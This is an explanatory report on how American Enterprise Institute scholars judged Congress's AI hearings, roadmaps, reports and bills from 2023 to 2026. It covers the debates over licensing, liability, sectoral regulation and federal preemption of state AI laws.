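# American Enterprise Institute scholars on Congress's AI plans and bills, 2023 to 2026

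## What has Congress tried to do about AI, and who at AEI has commented on it?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a public policy think tank in Washington that argues for free enterprise and limited government. Businessmen founded it in 1938. Their aim was to spread public understanding of the benefits of free, competitive enterprise, according to *American Enterprise Institute*, an introduction to AEI's publications in the online legal library HeinOnline. AEI has no tie to a political party, and a board of trustees governs it.

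Since 2023, several AEI scholars have written about Congress's attempts to make AI policy. Members of Congress have held hearings and closed-door forums, published two bipartisan reports and introduced dozens of bills. By early December 2026, this work had not led to a general law on how companies may build or release AI models.

### The institute and its commentators

AEI is funded mainly by donations. Impala, a data service on nonprofits, puts its revenue at $75.4 million and its operating budget at $72.8 million for the filing year 2025, and lists the Beth and Ravenel Curry Foundation, the Kern Family Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation as major supporters. ChatGPT writes Impala's summaries, so these figures are only a guide and cannot replace AEI's accounts. American charities must publish their tax returns but may withhold their donors' names, while private foundations must list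 the grants they make. Foundation money is therefore easier to trace than money from companies or individuals, and tax returns alone cannot show whether AI developers give to AEI.

AEI takes no positions on policy as an institution. DeSmog's *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*, a profile by a website critical of the institute, quotes AEI's explanation that tax law generally bars the organisation from trying to influence legislation, but individual scholars "frequently do take positions on policy and other issues" and may argue openly for or against a bill. An AEI article on the Senate's plans therefore reflects its author's views, and colleagues may disagree with it in print. The institute still seeks an audience in Congress. In an email about AEI's 2024 annual report, its president, Robert Doar, counted 68 congressional testimonies and 410 meetings or briefings across all subjects.

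Six people wrote most of the relevant commentary, much of it in short posts on AEI's blog, AEIdeas. John Bailey, who advised President George W. Bush on domestic policy, works on education and technology. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow, studies the economics of technology policy. Bronwyn Howell, of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, studies how regulation works in telecommunications and other markets. Daniel Lyons teaches telecommunications and administrative law at Boston College. James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow and former financial journalist, writes about economic growth and the technologies that might speed it up. Jim Harper, a lawyer and former counsel to congressional committees, specialises in privacy and constitutional law. Bailey, Howell, Lyons and Harper have written as nonresident fellows, who are not part of AEI's full-time staff.

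### From the first hearing to the draft bills

The events on which they commented run as follows.

- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable AI models.
- 21 June 2023: Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation and promised a series of expert forums.
- 13 September to 6 December 2023: Schumer and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, behind closed doors, with executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners.
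- 15 May 2024: The same four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which left the drafting of bills to the Senate's committees.
- 17 December 2024: A House task force under Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published its report.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, which the House had passed in May.
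- 11 December 2025: President Trump, after Congress had declined to put a similar bar into the annual defence bill, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- March 2026: The White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for one national policy in place of differing state laws.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that ran to 269 pages according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).
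- 23 July 2026: Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the developers of the most advanced models, with Trahan among its cosponsors.

In 2023, senators were asking whether the government should decide who may build a powerful AI model. By 2025, the dispute was over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI while Congress had no rules of its own. The 2026 drafts were attempts to settle both questions in one text.

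### The choices behind the bills

Suppose a start-up sells a medical advice app that runs on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI company. A man types in that he has chest pain. The app tells him it is probably indigestion, but he is having a heart attack.

Congress could try to prevent this before the app reaches anyone. Under a licensing regime, the AI company would need a government licence before it built or released the underlying model. Under pre-release approval, officials would test each model and clear it for release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with a new drug, and a substantially changed version might need a fresh clearance. Either method could stop a bad product, but it could also hold back a good one, including an app that would have told the man to call an ambulance.

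Congress could instead let companies decide whether to release their products and rely on liability, which is legal responsibility for harm, enforced by lawsuits afterward. The man, or his widow, could sue, but would have to show that the app was defective or its maker careless, and that the advice changed the outcome, since the heart attack was already under way when he asked. No official would vet the app, but the prospect of paying damages would give the start-up a reason to test it.

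The standard economic comparison of liability and regulation uses four considerations from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Liability works better where companies know more than officials about the dangers of their products, and it costs less to run because courts act only when something has gone wrong. Regulation works better where the harm could exceed what the company can pay, and where the injured are unlikely to sue because they cannot tell who hurt them or because each has lost too little. Shavell concluded that neither is best for every risk and that a combination often works better than either alone. The medical app mostly fits the case for liability, because there is one identifiable victim and an insurer could cover the loss. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would not fit, because no company could pay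 for the damage. Much of the disagreement about licensing arises because people have different cases in mind.

Some of the 2026 legislation takes a middle course. According to the summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties varying by developer size. These duties would apply before anyone is hurt, but they do not include obtaining a licence.

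Sectoral regulation leaves AI to the agencies and committees that already oversee each field. For the medical app, that means chiefly the FDA, which treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, while the Federal Trade Commission could act against false advertising. These agencies know their fields, but the FDA's authority is limited because it depends on the maker's intent. If the man had asked a general chatbot that nobody sells as a medical tool, he might have received the same bad answer from the same model, and the FDA might have had no authority over it. A single AI regulator could oversee the model itself, whatever people use it for, but it would have to learn about medicine, lending, hiring and every other field the model is used in, or work alongside the agencies that already oversee them.

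The last choice is between federal and state law. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and California forbids AI tools from suggesting that a licensed clinician is giving the advice when none is. A start-up that sells its app nationwide has to follow all such laws. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, would spare it that, but the rules it would face instead depend on what Congress puts in their place. The ten-year bar of 2025 came with no federal safety standard, whereas the Great American AI Act pairs preemption with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the act limits preemption to three years.

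These choices affect one another because most American injury law is state law. A broad enough preemption clause would block the widow's lawsuit as well as the Illinois statute, so anyone who wants both preemption and liability has to say which state laws survive. Federal approval can also block state lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's strictest review, because the federal device statute displaces state requirements that differ from its own. If Congress modelled AI approval on that statute, a company that won approval might be protected from similar lawsuits.

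### Where Congress stood in December 2026

Congress had passed laws on particular harms, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images, real or AI-made, published without the subject's consent. It had passed nothing comparable on the development of AI models, though Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of proposals in the two chambers by mid-September, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow.

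The bills stalled at different points. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. One would require developers of advanced AI to meet transparency rules, report incidents and undergo outside audits, duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. The House did pass a bill that week on what data centres pay for electricity, but it only requires state regulators to consider a new standard. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

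One obstacle was that leading Republicans doubted the need for a law. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not released it, and his deputy did not expect a vote.

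The lawmakers who did want a law disagreed about who should enforce it. Roll Call described three bipartisan safety measures that would each have relied on a different department. Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have let Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. None of the three measures would create a new AI agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023.

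Democrats also disagreed among themselves, chiefly over preemption. When the Great American AI Act appeared in June, a leading House Democrat undercut it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between members who would compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed any preemption that came with a weak federal standard.

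*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Any current bill, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce it.

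Democrats still need Republican votes despite their large new majorities. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would have to win over eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. A federal AI law in 2027 will probably have to be bipartisan or acceptable to the president.

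The choice between a single body and the existing ones has come up again, this time over Congress's own committees. Lau and colleagues wrote that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, and that some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Senate Democratic leadership race to Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports such a committee.

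## How did AEI scholars judge the Senate forums and roadmap and the House report?

The question of whether AI needs its own body in Congress was already open in June 2023, when Schumer announced a process that would run alongside the committees, which would still write the bills. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he argued that ordinary hearings were too slow. He said members make opening statements and then ask questions for five minutes each, on different issues, and the technology would have moved on by the time they agreed on a law. He wanted executives, researchers, union leaders and sceptics at one table, doing "years of work in a matter of months".

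Three AEI scholars dealt directly with the Senate forums and roadmap or the House report. Michael Strain, AEI's director of economic policy studies, spoke at one of the forums. Bailey welcomed the roadmap. Rinehart thought the House report should have gone further on energy supply and on removing old regulations.

### Nine meetings behind closed doors

After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. Schumer and his three colleagues, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, moderated the forums and counted more than 150 participants.

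In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Miller (2023) recorded who attended the forums and what they discussed. More than 65 senators attended the first session, where they could listen but not ask questions, and about 60 per cent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, objected to holding the session behind closed doors. Later sessions drew a wider mix of people, although the last one, on national security, had only two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests.

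Holding the forums in private did have benefits. Fortune (2023) reported one attendee's view that the senators who came wanted to learn and nobody was performing for the cameras. Privacy also allowed more unusual questions than a hearing would. At the session on long-term risks, Schumer gave each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to estimate the probability that AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

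AEI's scholars published little about the forums while they were going on. The closest to an early response is AEI's *Do We Need a Reboot?* (2023), an AEIdeas post about AI regulation in general, published three weeks after Schumer's speech. It argues that people who want to pause AI research count the dangers but forget what would be lost through delay. It cites a McKinsey estimate that fully deployed AI could add $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, with almost all the long-term gain depending on early adoption. This is weak support for a case about legislation because the estimate is of what AI might be worth, not how much of that any particular law would delay. The post's list of agencies already working on AI, including the FDA and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, is more useful because both the Senate and House reports later relied heavily on existing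 agencies.

### Strain at the workforce forum

The workforce forum on 1 November 2023 had fifteen guests, including the leaders of several unions. In a written statement, Strain (2023) told the senators that fears of mass unemployment and the wider fears about AI were both "overblown".

Strain argued that when a new technology lets workers produce more in an hour, firms compete harder to hire them and wages rise. Better-paid workers then buy more, and firms need more people to meet the extra demand. He noted that the unemployment rate has shown no upward trend over the past five decades, despite the arrival of the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and new factory robots. Strain did expect disruption. Middle-wage occupations had shrunk to about a quarter of all jobs by the mid-2010s, mostly because of computers and robots, but he argued that households had on the whole moved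 up the income scale. He wanted policy to smooth such changes without denying people the benefits of the technology.

The evidence is good but limited. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can stay flat while others give up and leave the labour force. Also, the machines in this history took over some tasks and left people better at the rest. The senators' roadmap later raised a case that Strain did not consider, in which increasingly capable general-purpose systems displace human workers over the long term.

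He wrote more briefly about catastrophe, arguing that AI was more likely to save humanity than to wipe it out because it was already helping scientists develop drugs, study volcanoes and detect asteroids. These benefits are real, but they do not show how large the danger is, since a technology that helps design medicines may also help someone design a pathogen.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, ended the session by saying that everyone could agree that AI posed "a very real and pressing risk" to the workforce. Strain, one of the fifteen guests, had written nearly the opposite. Schumer concluded that government must create guardrails against job displacement, whereas Strain thought the right response to disruption was "not to stop the clock".

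### What the senators recommended

The roadmap of May 2024 consists mostly of requests to committees, and many of them begin with "consider", "explore" or "review". The main ones were to:

- raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year;
- make sure that consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI, and fill any gaps;
- develop ways of testing what AI systems can do, and work out when a model should need an evaluation before release;
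- pass a comprehensive federal law on data privacy;
- consider whether developers, deployers and users need clearer rules on liability;
- help workers to retrain, and improve the immigration system for highly skilled scientists and engineers;
- legislate against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and consider action on other harmful deepfakes;
- decide when, if ever, to restrict exports of powerful AI systems or treat such systems as classified.

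The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up. According to the working group's summary, everyone at the second forum supported the commission's path of $8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Schumer told the workforce forum that the figure included science education and training programmes that Congress had already authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Authorising a programme does not fund it, and the roadmap listed several parts of that act that Congress had yet to fund in full.

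### Bailey's case for the roadmap

A week after the roadmap appeared, Bailey reviewed it warmly in AEI's *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024). He began by noting that the senators had left out a pause in research, a licensing regime and any expansive new regulatory scheme. As he read it, their overall guidance was for committees to write laws to "support AI advancements and minimize potential risks from AI", but in the roadmap those words refer more narrowly to legislation on partnerships between government and business.

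Bailey's summary captures the document's general direction, but it makes the senators sound more decided than they were. They asked committees to specify when the government should require an evaluation before release, and to review whether some uses of AI should be banned. Neither request amounts to a licensing regime, though the first could lead to pre-release approval if Congress required officials to clear the results.

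Bailey also liked the decision to return most of the work to committees, because they have expertise in particular sectors. Schumer had planned this from the start. It works well for questions that clearly belong to one committee, such as how Medicare should pay for AI tools, but less well for general-purpose models. The four senators had said they came together because AI did not fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction. Bailey did not say who should take up the questions that fall between committees.

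On safety, Bailey supported more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for testing facilities and for the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that evaluated advanced models. He also praised the senators for endorsing auditing standards that he called "voluntary." The roadmap supports commercial auditing standards but does not specify whether companies would have to follow them, which was one of the main questions a later bill would have to settle.

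Bailey went further than the senators on skills. He argued that relying on foreign talent creates risks, much as relying on foreign factories does, and pointed to a record fall in the maths scores of American fourth and eighth graders. He wanted better science and maths teaching at every level. He also wanted Congress to create a Heartland Visa, proposed by the Economic Innovation Group, for skilled immigrants who settle in places with shrinking populations or stagnant economies.

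Bailey was most worried about children. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, had 3.5 million daily users who averaged two hours a day on it, and he feared that such products would make loneliness worse. He credited the working group with emphasizing how AI affects young people's mental health, but that passage in the roadmap is about social media. Bailey was largely the one who extended the concern to AI companions, and this was far-sighted. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son.

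Finally, Bailey praised "AI Grand Challenges", competitions in which the government sets a hard technical problem and rewards those who make progress on it. They were modelled on similar programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the privately run XPRIZE.

He does not mention the $32 billion. This is a strange omission, because the NIST funding and the grand challenges he praised were both among the items the senators wanted to fund as spending rose to that figure. Someone who read only his post would learn that the roadmap proposed little new regulation, but not that it called for a large rise in federal spending.

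### What the critics wanted instead

Most civil society groups disliked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected reactions the day after it came out. IBM's chief executive praised it, and some advocates called it a first step, but many others thought the senators had wasted a year or given industry what it wanted.

The complaint about delay came from people with quite different priorities. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the forums a "stalling tactic". The Center for AI Policy, which was concerned with catastrophic risks, made a similar point in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), saying that after a year of listening, Senate leaders had not produced any draft legislation.

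Taken literally, that is wrong, because the four senators had introduced a bill in October 2023 and the roadmap endorsed several others by number. But these bills were mainly about research, data and studies, and would not have imposed general safety duties on frontier model developers. The group had published its own model bill, which would have created a government office to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

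Bailey thought that a bipartisan compromise would last longer, and that rules written in stages could change with the technology. He accepted that this might not satisfy people who wanted immediate and sweeping regulation. But they were right about the pace, and he did not address how little time was left. The Congress that had held the forums had less than eight months to run, and that December Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that lawmakers' high hopes of passing AI policy in that Congress had come to nothing.

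A second group of objections concerned discrimination. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the example of tenant-screening software that attaches one person's criminal or eviction record to another person with a similar name, an error that affects Black and Latino applicants most. He noted that the senators had acknowledged only that "some have concerns". The roadmap went slightly further than that, also saying that regulators must be able to get the information they need to enforce existing law. Bailey's post does not discuss discrimination.

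He also did not answer the objection about money. Kak and Myers West feared that much of the $32 billion would flow back to the companies that own the computing infrastructure. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made the same point and added that the roadmap did not mention market concentration. The senators wanted to fund a shared national research resource so that people in all fifty states could take part in AI research. That would spread access, but it would not by itself change who sells the computing. Supporters of free markets might have been expected to share the objection, at least in part, because it is about subsidies to large firms.

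### Relying on the agencies that exist

On 4 June 2024 another AEI scholar, Brian Miller, urged Congress to rely on agencies' existing powers, though he was speaking for himself and only about health care. Miller, a hospital doctor and nonresident fellow, had worked for four federal regulators. He was testifying before the Joint Economic Committee, which Heinrich, one of the four senators, chaired. The hearing record is *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024).

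Miller described doctors who spend six hours a day on patient records, and said that AI could take over much of this work. He warned that if Congress went too far now, it would be like "putting airbags in cars in 1920". The FDA and the federal office for health information technology already had powers they could use. His argument is strong for hospital software, where regulators know the field and a doctor usually mediates between the software and the patient. It is weaker for general chatbots, which may fall outside the FDA's authority.

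The House task force built its report on the same approach. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix 2024) describes a 253-page document with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The report's principles start with whether an AI problem is new or an old one that existing law already covers. Regulators in each sector should then handle problems in their own fields, and Congress should proceed in small steps as it learns more.

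This works only if the regulators have enough staff and money. Obernolte said at the launch that they were already doing the job and that Congress should give them tools and resources, although he thought many departments had enough money. Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024) noted that Congress was then preparing a stopgap budget that would keep key technology agencies underfunded. ThreatBeat's *AI regulation* advertised a conversation at AEI in which Harper and Obernolte were to discuss the balance between regulation and innovation.

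### Rinehart on power and permits

Rinehart discussed the House report with Digital Future Daily, a Politico newsletter, in the week the report came out. His main complaint was about electricity. He said the task force had tied data centres' power needs to grid modernisation and not to general permitting reform, and had recommended nothing to speed up construction, although it recognised that the country would need more generation. He added that he might be reading too much into this.

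Modernising the grid means improving the lines, transformers and control systems that carry electricity, while permitting reform means shortening the reviews and approvals a developer needs before building a power station or transmission line, whatever the electricity is for. If the main problem is that new plants wait years for permission, better equipment on the existing grid will be of limited help.

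The energy chapter largely supports his view. SSTI, a regional innovation nonprofit, quotes the task force's warning that the grid "cannot reliably meet future needs". *House releases Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Task Force report* (2024), from the utilities trade association UTC, notes that the task force treated reliable and affordable power as a national security matter. Its recommendations were milder. It wanted more research, better measurement of data centres' power use, wider use of AI in the energy sector, and a place for AI in discussions of grid modernisation. It also wanted the customers who benefit from new infrastructure to bear most of the cost. None of this would shorten the wait for a permit. In the task force's defence, permitting law also covers pipelines, wind farms and much else, and a panel on AI had no special claim to rewrite it.

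Rinehart also complained that the task force had missed a chance to use AI for deregulation. The health department had used AI to find outdated rules during Trump's first term, and the Biden administration continued the work. The House report mentioned the idea in passing without fully endorsing it. There was some evidence that it could be done on a large scale. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had told the Joint Economic Committee in June that Ohio had used an AI tool to help remove 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. A word count doesn't measure how much easier the rules became to follow, and someone must still check that the software has not marked a useful protection as obsolete.

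### A warmer reception for the House

The House report was better received than the Senate roadmap, even by some of the same people. The Center for AI Policy called the report a "landmark" and was pleased that it recognised some risks of AI as new. The ACLU, which had condemned the roadmap, thought the report was suitably cautious on privacy and civil rights. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, liked the report's reliance on sectoral regulators.

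The report drew criticism from both sides. Thierer welcomed its principles but said it "completely punts" on the growing number of state AI laws. Kate Brennan of AI Now thought it described harms such as bias and job losses at length but offered few meaningful policies against them.

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, criticized the basic approach. She argued that a system in which each regulator acts in its own sector, and only after harm has occurred, allows preventable injuries. She wanted companies to build in safeguards and meet transparency requirements early in development. The companion chatbots that had worried Bailey illustrate her point. A lonely teenager's chatbot is not a medical device, a school service or a financial product, so apart from general consumer protection law, it is hard to say which regulator should have overseen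 it.

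## Why do AEI scholars oppose licensing AI models?

Howell and Lyons argue at length against licensing AI models. Howell thinks nobody knows enough about what the models will do to approve them in advance. Lyons agrees, and adds that approval would protect the largest companies from competition. Bailey was glad that the Senate roadmap left licensing out, but he did not argue the point as fully. A single licensing body could still have examined the model behind a companion chatbot, regardless of how its maker marketed the chatbot.

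### What the proposals would have required

Altman made his proposal at a hearing in May 2023, in answer to a question from Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. He wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Pillsbury, a law firm that summarised the hearing, wrote that he suggested basing the licence requirement on a model's size or, as he preferred, on what it can do, such as manipulate people or help create new biological agents. He later said that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone, and that open-source models and small start-ups were "obviously important", according to Mammoth Times' *Should AI development require a license*.

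One of the other two witnesses, New York University professor Gary Marcus, suggested a system closer to the FDA's, in which a developer would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms. The other, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted to regulate AI "at the point of risk", which she defined, according to the U.S. Senate record, as the point where technology meets society. Her position was the closest of the three to Howell's.

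That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The licence would therefore depend more on how a company works than on an assessment of each model. People harmed by AI could still sue.

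The idea of approving each model returned in 2026. In April, Anthropic said it would not yet release its Mythos model to the public because internal tests showed it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Press reports described a milder plan. One option, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), was a review by intelligence and cybersecurity officials who would not necessarily be able to block a release. On 8 May, Lyons and James Pethokoukis each published a response objecting to the FDA-style version.

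### Howell on risk and uncertainty

Howell starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. A fire insurer deals in risk because it can estimate from past records how many houses will burn, though not which ones. A company that releases a general-purpose model also faces uncertainty, because customers will find uses for it that nobody has thought of. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the European Union's AI Act and 101 in President Biden's executive order on AI, which did not mention uncertainty.

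Howell made her fullest argument that October in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024). She reasons that risk management depends on knowing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. That suits older software, which engineers make steadily more precise. But generative models adapt and produce endlessly varied output, so no list of their possible failures is complete, and people use them in workplaces and markets that are also unpredictable. She concludes that rules based on predicting harm cannot prevent the harms nobody foresaw, so society will have to learn about some of them by suffering them. She wants rules for particular uses, ways to compensate people who are hurt, and insurance.

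Several months earlier, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) had discussed in *Regulating AI* how AI differs from medicine. Howell said that the people at risk from a new drug are those who take it, and that earlier research gives some idea of a dangerous dose. An AI developer can test its model and publish the results, but may not control what others build with the model, especially if it is open source.

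Howell's favourite warning is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required someone to carry a red flag at least sixty yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) criticises the law for holding vehicles to walking pace, guarding against a danger more typical of bolting horses, and leaving pedestrians unprepared for fast cars after its repeal in 1896. The post claims that more people were hurt as a result but gives no figures. The example is a good argument against writing rules too early, but it does little to show that governments should never require permission, since they later licensed drivers and set safety standards for vehicles.

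Supporters of licensing agree that AI is unpredictable but see that as a reason to require licenses. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) argued that models were already developing dangerous capabilities, such as helping non-experts cause pandemics, and that even leading companies struggled to predict which skills would come next. It said risk management therefore "cannot be optional".

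Uncertainty alone does not settle which side is right. As Howell told Pethokoukis, it is "a two-sided thing", and the surprise could be a cure or a disaster. Whether people can recover from the bad surprises matters more. Howell's case for learning from experience is convincing when a chatbot gives poor tax advice, because some customers lose money, but the company fixes the fault and other companies learn from it. The case is weak for an engineered epidemic, because people would learn from it only after many had died.

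She supported it with a count by Stanford researchers of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used the technology. That is some evidence about everyday harms but little evidence about rare catastrophes, since most years would pass without one even if the danger were serious.

A regulator also does not need a complete list of outcomes to test for known dangers, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or break into a bank. Anthropic's tests of Mythos found a danger of this sort before the public had access. Howell's argument is a good reason to distrust a certificate that a model is safe in general, but it does not rule out tests for specific dangers. She seems open to some of these. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes her report on the possible benefits of letting independent evaluators examine developers'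 models and training data.

LawAI, a research group on law and AI, combines parts of both positions. It wants governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. This addresses one of Howell's better objections, that the state knows no more than the developers do, by treating that ignorance as something governments can reduce.

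### Lyons on drugs and false security

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, applies Howell's distinction to the FDA comparison. He argues that a drug's dangers are bounded and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed. A model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and on an almost unlimited range of requests. Developers have full access to their own models and still cannot stop them hallucinating, or presenting something false as fact, so he doubts that officials could certify a model as safe. He accepts that certification might reduce some risks, but thinks it would give at most "a false sense of security".

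AI models do differ from drugs, but less than he suggests. A pill's chemistry stays the same, but patients vary and take it alongside other medicines. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its known harms, without promising that it is harmless, and keeps monitoring it after approval. Marcus proposed roughly the same process for AI. Under such a review, a model could pass even if it sometimes invented a court case, but could fail if it let an amateur shut down a hospital's computers.

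Lyons could have put more emphasis on how often models change. A drug company sells the same molecule for years, while AI developers keep updating their models and customers connect them to new tools. A regulator would have to either test many versions or let a certificate go out of date.

In his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, Pethokoukis (2026) stated his preference in the title, *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*. He thought it didn't matter for policy whether Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do, because the model had already changed the political debate. But he thought it had not changed "the right answer", and he responded to FDA-style approval with "Yikes." A report card, in the ordinary sense, would tell customers and officials how a model had performed without giving anyone the power to block its release. That would suit a model that gives bad tax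 advice, since customers could switch to another. It would do less about a model that is very good at hacking, because a high mark would attract people who want to use it for attacks.

### Who could afford a licence

Lyons also objects to licensing on competition grounds, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a start-up can. He does not doubt that Altman's safety concerns are sincere, but he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". Howell (2024) is more generous about motives, writing in *AI Regulation Increases Certainty* that a cynic might see early leaders pulling up the drawbridge behind them, while a realist might see companies that wanted clearer rules in a confusing market.

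People outside free-market think tanks share this worry. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that small companies and researchers raised it that year, when Microsoft came out for licensing. Tom Wheeler, a Democrat who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He wrote in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that these licences had ended up protecting the businesses that held them. But he still wanted a new federal agency to enforce AI standards that applied to everyone.

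To take an invented example, suppose that approval costs $5 million for a company of any size. That is half a year's revenue for a firm with $10 million in annual revenue, but only 0.05% for a firm with $10 billion.

| Rule | Cost to the $10 million firm | Cost to the $10 billion firm |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer needs one approval a year | 50% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |
| Every developer needs approval for each of five releases a year | 250% of revenue | 0.25% of revenue |
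| One approval a year, with firms under $100 million in revenue exempt | Nothing | 0.05% of revenue |
| One approval a year for models above a compute threshold, and only the large firm trains one | Nothing | 0.05% of revenue |
| One approval a year for models above a compute threshold, and both firms train one | 50% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |

Without a threshold, the small firm's burden is a thousand times heavier as a share of revenue, so Lyons is right about a rule like that. A revenue threshold would spare this firm, but a company that grew from $99 million to $101 million would suddenly owe $5 million. The threshold would also exempt a small firm with a very dangerous model.

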